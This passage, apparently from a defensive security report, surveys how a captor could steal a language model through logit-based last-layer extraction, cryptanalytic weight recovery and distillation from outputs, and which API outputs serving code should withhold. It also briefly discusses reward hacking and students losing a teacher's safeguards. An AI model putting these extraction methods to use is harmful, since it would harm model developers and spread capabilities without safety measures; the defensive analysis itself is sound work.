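*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of model stealing. The first is accuracy, which means producing a model that does as well as the target on some kind of task, as distillation attempts to do. The second is fidelity, which means producing a model that gives nearly the same output as the target on every input. The attacks below aim at fidelity by working out the target's weights.

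Two networks can agree on every input and still have different weights. Consider these two functions:

3 · max(2*x* − 4, 0) and 6 · max(*x* − 2, 0).

Two different sets of weights can give the same result for every *x*, so no number of queries can tell them apart. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains why agreement in predictions does not identify a network's parameters. The difference would not matter to a captor, because either set works equally well. Researchers therefore count an attack as successful if it recovers any one of the equivalent sets of weights.

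### How logits reveal the last layer

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector **h**. It multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to get the logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary:

**z** = *W***h**.

*W* has one row per token and *d* columns, and *d*, the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and that the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these logits:

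| | Prompt 1, **h** = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, **h** = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, **h** = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Token B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Token C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Token D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column equals the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would add a column that is also a combination of the first two, because every hidden vector is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker adds, which reveals that the hidden dimension is two.

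With a real model, rounding errors keep the columns from combining exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each additional direction contributes to the data and looked for a sharp drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The attacker can also recover *W* from the same logits, but only in a scrambled form. In the toy example, the attacker can replace *W* with the first two columns of the table, which equal *WG*, where *G* is the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The attacker does not know *G* and cannot find it from the logits alone, because (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹**h**) = *W***h** for any invertible *G*.

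### What the attack recovered in 2024

No commercial service returned full logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which are the logits shifted by a common amount. It also let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four chosen tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token. They calculated the logits of the whole vocabulary from the differences between the chosen tokens' log-probabilities and the reference token's.

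| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed all five dimensions. The researchers recovered *W* only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness and estimates the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

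OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical API as one that returns only the chosen token's score and does not allow logit bias.

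### Why it stops at the last layer

The attack works because the last step is a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers compute **h** through many nonlinear steps, so their outputs do not combine this simply. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further and said they did not expect to steal an entire production model bit for bit.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so *W* holds about 1.05 billion of its 70 billion weights, or 1.5%.

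Narrowing down the unknown *G* is also hard. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who found the ellipsoid's exact shape would know *G* up to a rotation or reflection. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipsoid for a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, they estimated that an attacker would need about 34 million logit vectors, costing over $16 million in API fees.

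A captor would pay no fees, but it would still have to fit the ellipsoid, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of *d*. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate, by extrapolation, that the fitting would take thousands of years on 64 processors. A faster algorithm might exist, but it would still recover only one layer.

Developers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. This could help an attacker, because only the right *G* would turn the scrambled matrix into numbers that fit the storage format. Carlini and colleagues note that finding *G* is computationally intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

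### Exact extraction of small networks

Researchers have recovered whole networks through queries, but only very small ones. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The function 3 · max(2*x* − 4, 0) is a network with one such neuron. Its output is zero until *x* reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6, so an attacker can find the 2 and the 6 with a few queries.

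A larger network has many such bends, and the attack proceeds layer by layer:

1. The attacker varies the input until the slope of the output changes, which means that some neuron has switched on or off.
2. It measures the change of slope in many directions, which gives that neuron's weights up to a common factor.
3. It determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active, which gives the sign.
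4. Once it has all the neurons in a layer, it uses them to calculate the inputs to the next layer and starts again.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since 2020, when researchers extracted a network with 100,000 weights that recognized handwritten digits. In 2024 another group reported extracting 1.2 million weights, but its experiments started from the correct absolute values and recovered only the signs. Liu and colleagues extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons without starting from the absolute values. The error was at most 0.036% on 73% of possible inputs.

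All these attacks used the network's raw numerical outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat", which is closer to seeing only a chosen token. They recovered every neuron active on more than 1% of random inputs, and their copies chose the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

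| Target | What the attacker saw | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-recognition network (2020) | Raw outputs | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (Ito and colleagues) | Labels | about 13,500 | about 5 billion |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons (Ito and colleagues) | Labels | about 14,100 | about 106 billion |

The six-layer network took about 7.5 million queries per weight. It had only 4% more weights than the four-layer one but took 20 times as many queries, mainly because Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many bends to recover the deeper layers.

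A captor can make many queries, but these attacks also depend on conditions that language models do not meet. The attacker must change the input by tiny amounts, whereas a prompt consists of whole tokens. The network must also calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits, because the changes in slope are minute. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the attacks on its own larger image networks, partly because they use 16-bit arithmetic. Language models also contain components the attacks do not handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of the text.

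Recent work is reducing some of these obstacles. Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) shows how to infer them during the attack, given raw outputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting, and its results have no immediate practical implications.

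Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, came closest to recovering parts of a modern language model. They isolated single feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a model's weights, from small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. With up to 28 million queries to a Qwen block running in 64-bit arithmetic, they approximated about 6.7 million weights very closely. At the lower precisions they tested, the median output error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and they never reproduced every stored weight.

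However, Shi and Fu fed numbers directly into the block and read its output, and an enclave prevents both. They say that inferring a block's responses from the whole model's output is still an unsolved problem.

### How many tokens would it take at least?

Even a perfect method would need enough data. A model with one trillion 8-bit weights holds 8 trillion bits. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each output token can take one of 128,000 values and so carries at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. To single out one set of weights among all possible sets, the captor needs *n* tokens, where

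128,000^*n* ≥ 2^(8 × 10¹²), or *n* ≥ about 470 billion.

This is a lower bound based on information content, not a method for recovering the weights. The true requirement could be much higher, because ordinary text is predictable and a typical token carries far fewer than 17 bits. It could also be lower for a real model, because training does not produce arbitrary weights, and a captor that already had a closely related model would have less to learn.

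The 100-node facility could produce 470 billion tokens in about four days at DeepSeek's speed, so the floor alone does not protect the weights. If a token budget stopped each of 100 enclaves after a billion tokens, the captor would have at most 100 billion tokens, which could specify no more than about 21% of the bits in arbitrary weights, whatever method it used.

Returned scores loosen the bound because they carry extra bits. Assuming 16 bits per score:

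| Returned at each step | Most bits per token | Fewest tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | 17 | 470 billion |
| The chosen token and its score | 33 | 240 billion |
| The scores of all 128,000 tokens | 2 million | 4 million |

The last figure is too low in practice. If the hidden dimension is 8,192 and the last layer is known, 8,192 of the scores roughly determine all the others, which raises the minimum to about 60 million tokens.

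### What the serving code should never return

The serving code should return text and nothing else about how the model chose it. It should leave out:

- logits and log-probabilities, including the score of the chosen token;
- any option to add a bias to a token's score;
- hidden vectors and the outputs of individual layers, including through debugging functions.

The bias option has to be removed even if the code returns no scores. Carlini and colleagues raised and lowered biases until the chosen token changed, and recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries on average. Some customers use the option to control the model's wording, and a list of forbidden tokens would meet part of that need without enabling the attack.

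Adding random noise to the scores is a weaker defense after a seizure. If the serving code draws fresh noise for each query, a captor can repeat the query and average the noise away. Leaving out the scores avoids this problem.

Without scores, the captor can only estimate probabilities by counting repeated answers, which is slow for rare tokens. If a token appears once in a million answers, measuring its probability to within about 1% would take around 10 billion samples, or eight node-days for a single prompt. The attack on the last layer needs thousands of prompts, because it needs more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions.

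Using only the chosen token's score and the model's response time, Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of 32 open models with an average error of 23%. For models with at least 3 billion weights, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights to within about 53%. They needed over 200 billion tokens, which would be expensive for a customer, but the 100 nodes could generate that many in less than two days. These estimates describe the model's size and shape but contain none of its weights. A captor could probably learn the total size more easily from the disk space the encrypted weights take up.

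## How much ability does a student model gain from a teacher's outputs?

A captor that cannot recover the weights can still train a student model to do the same work. The student's gain depends on how capable it was before training, which of the teacher's outputs the captor can see, and how many of them it collects. The Frontier Model Forum names another factor, the computing power available to train the student.

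### Five ways to use a teacher

| Method | What the student learns from | What the enclave must return | Cheap when queries are unlimited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | The teacher's finished answers | Text | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | Every step on the way to the answer | The trace, which most services hide | Only if the captor can see the traces |
| Logits | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | Scores for the whole vocabulary | No, if the enclave returns only text |
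| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote | Scores for text that the captor supplies | No, if the enclave returns only text |
| Teacher as judge | Grades for the student's attempts | Text, often a single number | Yes |

Training on final answers and training on reasoning traces both use supervised fine-tuning and differ only in the recorded text. For each token *a* in that text, training reduces the loss −log *q*(*a*), where *q*(*a*) is the probability that the student gave to that token. If the record for a geometry problem contains just the answer "204", the student doesn't see how to reach it, whereas a trace shows all the steps, including wrong turns and checks.

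A trace can also teach a wrong shortcut. In an NVIDIA contest, about 4,000 teams tuned the same open model, which has 30 billion weights, to solve puzzles. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, the best teams checked their traces and repaired faulty ones before training, and plain pairs of prompts and answers were less useful. Puzzle-solving programs, rather than a teacher model, wrote those traces, but a captor would have the same reason to check the traces it collects.

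With unlimited queries, the captor can ask the same question dozens of times, test each answer with a program, and train the student only on the correct ones. DeepSeek used this method, called rejection sampling, on its own models' outputs when it built R1. The captor uses only machine time on discarded answers, which a customer would have to pay for.

#### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

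Logits show the student how the teacher rated every alternative to the token it chose. Suppose a text begins "The sky is" and only three tokens can follow. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, the usual training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which is zero when the two agree completely:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)).

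| Next token | Teacher, *p* | Student, *q* | *p* log(*p* / *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| clear | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| gray | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 |

To reduce this loss, training raises the student's score for "blue" and lowers the other two, in proportion to the differences *p* − *q*: +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. A student that learns from text gets only one token at a time. If the recorded token is "blue", training changes the scores in proportion to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, as though "blue" were the only acceptable word. If it is "gray", training raises the score for "gray" and lowers the score for "blue".

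Over many samples, "blue" appears 70% of the time, "clear" 20% and "gray" 10%, and the average push is again +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Training on text therefore moves the student in the same direction as training on logits, but with much more noise. A captor with unlimited queries can reduce that noise by collecting more text, so withholding logits slows distillation but does not prevent it.

#### Scoring the student's own text

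In the methods above, the student studies text that the teacher wrote. When the student later answers by itself, it makes mistakes that the teacher never made, and its training data contain no example of how to continue from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the answer and returns the probability that it would have given to each token.
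3. Training makes a token less likely if the student rated it higher than the teacher did, and more likely if the student rated it lower.

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, uses the reverse KL divergence as the loss, which swaps *p* and *q*:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*a*) log(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)).

In the example above, it comes to 0.092. If the student writes "gray", the penalty for that token is log(0.2 / 0.1), or about 0.69. If it writes "blue", the penalty is log(0.5 / 0.7), or about −0.34, which counts as a reward. So the student gets a correction for every token it writes rather than one grade for the whole answer.

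The method works mostly between models of the same family. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, a teacher that resembles the student has little new to teach it, while guidance from a very different teacher is often ineffective. A captor's student would probably come from a different family than the seized model. The two models might not even divide text into the same tokens, which would make their probabilities hard to compare.

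The captor cannot do this kind of scoring if the enclave returns only text. The captor could approximate the scoring by showing the teacher a flawed solution from the student and asking where the first error is and how the solution should continue from there. This takes many more queries, which the captor is able to make.

#### The teacher as judge

A model can also learn from another model's judgments about which answers are better and why, as OpenAI notes. These judgments can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method has the student answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward *r* with the others in its group:

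*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a teacher grades four answers 9, 6, 6 and 3, their values of *A* are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, while the middle two have little effect.

A teacher can grade a student's answers with very little output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek graded these with fixed rules, but a teacher using ten tokens per answer would need 53 million output tokens, which one node produces in about an hour at DeepSeek's speed. If the teacher first reasoned for 1,000 tokens about each answer, the grading would take about four days. The node would also have to process all the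 answers as input, which a budget that counts only output tokens would not limit.

In mathematics and programming, the captor may not need a judge, because a program can compare the result with the known answer or run the code against tests. A judge is more useful for essays, advice or research plans, where no such test exists. To train R1 on general questions, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to cancel out any preference for the first one. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a separate reward model.

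A student that trains for a long time against a model's judgment tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used model-based preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. It calls scaling reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks without a reliable test. Unlimited queries do not remove the risk of reward hacking, because the teacher can make the same misjudgment every time.

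### Teacher strength, student size and data

The largest controlled experiments on distillation concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, with the KL loss described above. In one set of runs, the researchers trained six teachers of different sizes and distilled each into many students. In another, they kept the student and its data fixed and varied the teacher.

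They measured each model by its cross-entropy *L*, the average of −log *q* for the tokens that really come next in a text. A lower value means better predictions. The student's loss *L*_S follows this relation:

*L*_S = *L*_T + *g* × (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^γ,

*g* = *L*_T^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*L*_T / (*d*₁ × *L*₀))^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁).

Here *L*_T is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of weights in the student and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *L*₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used in the fit.

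As the student gets larger or sees more data, the term in brackets shrinks by less and less, and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A few students in the experiments did better than their teachers. The formula, read strictly, rules this out because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. It has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training data because these affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

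#### How a better teacher can make a worse student

If the teacher improves, *L*_T falls but *g* rises. A better teacher offers the student more to learn, but the student also finds it harder to imitate. Beyond some point, the second effect outweighs the first. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The following losses are invented to show the pattern:

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Gap that the student cannot close | Student's loss |
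|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.60 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 2.30 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| Strong | 2.00 | 0.55 | 2.55 |

The strong teacher produces a worse student than the medium teacher does, but a better one than the weak teacher does. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how well the student can learn compared with the teacher, not only on their sizes. A student of the same size with more training data can therefore benefit from a better teacher.

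A captor has only one teacher, so it cannot pick a weaker one that suits its student. It could train an open model on the seized model's answers, then use that model to teach a smaller student. It could also ask the seized model for simpler explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) supports the idea that explaining well matters as much as raw ability. The paper trained a teacher with 7 billion weights and rewarded it for outputs that help a student learn. Students trained on these outputs did better than students trained on carefully edited traces from models many times larger.

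#### When distillation beats ordinary training

With a modest number of tokens, a distilled student does better than the same model trained directly on text. With enough tokens or computing power, ordinary training always does as well, though larger students need more to reach that point. Distillation saves computing power only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, so Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training for anyone who would have to train a teacher just to produce one student.

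"Distillation Scaling Laws" divides the computation into training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher. A captor would need its own computers only for training the student, which the paper calls the best case for distillation. But the captor's student would get less information than the paper's students, which learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token. The paper's scaling law also covers the prediction of ordinary text and does not directly cover solving mathematics problems or writing software. A captor could download an open model that already predicts text, so these experiments mostly did not measure the abilities it would want from a frontier model.

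### Distilling reasoning into smaller models

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much reasoning ability a small model can learn from text alone. Its R1 model has the same architecture as V3, with 671 billion weights, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek generated training examples with R1 and fine-tuned existing open models on them, without any reinforcement learning afterward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the number of examples at about 800,000 for the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

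It published the students' scores on four tests, in percent. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, and its 2024 edition has 30 problems. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
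| Student, 1.5 billion weights (Qwen) | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student with 32 billion weights reached between 87% and 97% of its teacher's scores with about a twentieth of the weights. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this student and the 70-billion-weight one also outperformed o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model released a few months earlier, in coding and mathematics. The gains from size shrink quickly on these tests. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion weights nearly doubled the AIME score, while going from 14 to 32 billion added three points.

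These students learned from the complete reasoning traces that R1 displays. A captor might not see any traces, but it could easily generate enough text. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, 800,000 examples would contain 4 billion tokens, which is about three days of output from one node. If the captor discarded nine out of ten attempts, it would need a month on one node or seven and a half hours on 100 nodes.

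#### Compared with reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, without any of R1's examples. It scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled student of the same size scored higher on all four benchmarks, by almost 26 points on AIME.

A study from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers a possible reason. It found that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first try but does not let it solve problems beyond the original model's reach, according to The Decoder's *So-called reasoning models are more efficient but not more capable*. With many attempts per problem, the original models solved more. A teacher's traces can add approaches that the original model lacks, as Javaheri and colleagues also argue.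 The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the researchers trained on narrow sets of mathematics problems, so the study could not show the limits of reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

Large models can learn to reason without a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's score. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model also learned to reason "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". R1-Zero is a less clear case. DeepSeek acknowledges that its starting model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. DeepSeek denies adding such answers on purpose.

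Distillation therefore looks most valuable to a captor with a small student model or little computing power. A captor that could run large-scale reinforcement learning would gain less from distillation, though Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that a student benefits from both methods.

### How many examples does a student need?

A thousand well-chosen examples can produce most of the gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 random examples and on the whole collection.

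| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

When trained on 59 times as much data, the student solved only one more of the 30 AIME problems than when trained on the selected thousand examples, and its scores on the other two tests barely changed. Choosing the examples well had a larger effect, since the student solved four more AIME problems with the selected thousand than with a random thousand.

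More data can still help. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on about 800,000 examples, reached 72.6% on AIME, 94.3% on MATH-500 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. Its examples came from a different teacher and it started from a slightly different version of Qwen2.5, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference. Still, it is plausible that returns ended early on MATH-500, where there was little left to gain, and continued on the harder contest problems.

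A captor would therefore run short of hard questions and ways to check the answers long before it ran out of text. Participants in NVIDIA's contest similarly came to think that verified traces matter more than a large number of unfiltered ones.

Part of a student's gain may not come from the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open models to answer questions about finance. A model that learned from its own outputs scored the same as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese model. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells such models, and they tested only one field, so the result may not hold elsewhere. It suggests that distillation studies should include a student trained on its own answers, to separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of extra practice.

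### Do exact reasoning traces make a better student?

OpenAI ran an internal study to measure how much more cybersecurity skill a student gains when it trains on the traces that OpenAI hides. Each training run began with the same pretrained student, so any difference in results came from the training data. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO.

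| | Comparison student | Exact-trace student |
|---|---|---|
| Final responses | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher's interactions with tools | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Summaries, as users see them | The exact traces |

After supervised fine-tuning, the exact-trace student generally did better on cybersecurity tests. IT之家 and Asianet Newsable also report this result. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and accounts of this stage differ. OKDIARIO reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computing power OpenAI tested, and that the comparison student did better with less. According to Asianet Newsable, the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the students could use more computing power on each task.

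*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a short blog post, describes the students trained on exact traces as better after fine-tuning and "lightweight" reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention the budget. The advantage after reinforcement learning probably does depend on a large budget, because the other two accounts are consistent with each other and OKDIARIO's is the most detailed. None of the accounts gives scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

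One possible explanation is that exact traces teach the student to reason at length. A student that reaches its length limit before it finishes would do worse than one that learned from short summaries, but with a high enough limit, the longer reasoning would help. Reinforcement learning also gives a student practice in finding its own steps, which may replace some of what the traces contain. These are guesses, and the published accounts do not test them.

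According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result only partly supports this. A captor that trains its student further and then runs it with little compute might lose nothing by missing the traces. One that wants the best performance on a few difficult targets, and can give the student plenty of time for each, would lose more. Together with Javaheri and colleagues' results for expanded summaries, the study suggests that visible text provides much of what a distiller needs, except possibly on the hardest tasks.

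### Which abilities transfer

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers closed little or none of their gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. Many developers believed at the time that they could copy ChatGPT cheaply this way. The student models had between 1.5 and 13 billion weights and were trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first considered the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's own, and the gap appeared later in automatic tests.

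The students had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and well-organized paragraphs, but their answers were no better informed than before. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that anyone who wanted a better open model should improve the starting model rather than imitate a proprietary one.

Later results changed this conclusion for reasoning. The R1 students solve problems whose answers a program can check, so a persuasive style cannot explain their scores. Their training data included the intermediate steps, concentrated on reasoning, and were far larger than anything in the 2023 experiments. Their starting models were also stronger. The 2023 warning about coverage still holds, and it favors a captor that knows which skills it wants, because a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many (CNAS, 2026).

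#### Abilities that transfer well

A student learns format and tone from little data, as the 2023 study shows, but this makes it more pleasant to use rather than more capable. Competition mathematics transfers almost as readily. Even the R1 student with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% on MATH-500, while its teacher, with more than 400 times as many weights, scored 97.3%.

Programming ability transfers too, but it needs a larger student. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest R1 student reached only a quarter of its teacher's score, while the one with 32 billion weights reached 87% of it. Mathematics and programming also suit further training, because the student can practice on automatically checked problems once the teacher is no longer available. OpenAI's study suggests that cybersecurity skills can transfer along with programming.

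#### Abilities that transfer poorly

Broad knowledge is harder to copy, because each fact has to appear somewhere in the answers and the student needs room to store it. A method for solving equations works on thousands of equations, while the boiling point of one compound helps with few other questions. The R1 students' results on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, suggest this difference. The smallest student did well on MATH-500 but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%. The students with 32 and 70 billion weights were also further behind the teacher on GPQA Diamond than on MATH-500. A captor could ask the seized model for facts in bulk, but it could get many of them more easily from the web or a large open model.

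There is little evidence on long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The R1 students provide little of it because R1 was weak at these tasks. DeepSeek states that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and that it improved little on V3 in software engineering because slow evaluations had kept DeepSeek from applying large-scale reinforcement learning there. More recent teachers are much better at such work, and OpenAI's students learned from records of tool use, but the published accounts don't report how well those students handled long tasks.

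Long tasks may be difficult for the student. If it makes a small error at step 5 of a 200-step task, it reaches a situation that the teacher's records may not include, and further errors then build up. A student that handled each step correctly 99% of the time and could not recover from an error would complete all 200 steps only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed 82% of the time. On-policy distillation was designed for this kind of problem, but it needs scores that a text-only enclave does not return. The captor could instead have the student attempt the task, hand the work to the seized model wherever the student fails, and train on the teacher's repairs. This would require many machines to run the tasks and could only be done while the enclave was still running.

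Habits that the training examples do not show may not transfer either. In the CTGT study, the Chinese teacher's censorship was 45 percentage points higher on topics sensitive to China than on comparable questions. The students that learned finance from it stayed at the censorship level of the American model they started from. By the same logic, a student trained on a frontier model's programming answers would probably not acquire that model's refusals. OpenAI describes this as a main safety concern about distillation, because the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

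## Could a captor build an equal of the frontier model this way?

A student model that has learned mathematics and programming from a seized model can still be much weaker overall. To train one that comes close to the seized model, the captor also needs a strong starting model, computing power, engineers who know how to train large models, and a stock of prompts and practice tasks. The seized model can help write the prompts and tasks, but the captor has to find the rest elsewhere.

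### What the captor needs besides outputs

The starting model is the easiest part, because a captor can skip pretraining by using an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2.

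Training the student on the teacher's text takes little computing power by comparison. Nathan Lambert's February 2026 Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, estimates that the campaigns Anthropic had just reported produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 operations, under 3% of what Epoch AI estimates for V3's own training. Assuming each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 800 GPUs would finish in a little over three days.

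Reinforcement learning requires more from the captor, because the student model has to write its own attempts at every problem. Lambert notes that this takes most of the computing power and that another model's text cannot replace the student's attempts. The seized model can grade the attempts, but the captor needs its own GPUs to produce them.

Experienced engineers matter because distillation often goes wrong. Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. In a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the best teacher is often smaller than the strongest model available, as the capacity gap would suggest. The captor's engineers would have to use the seized model as the teacher even if it suited their student poorly.

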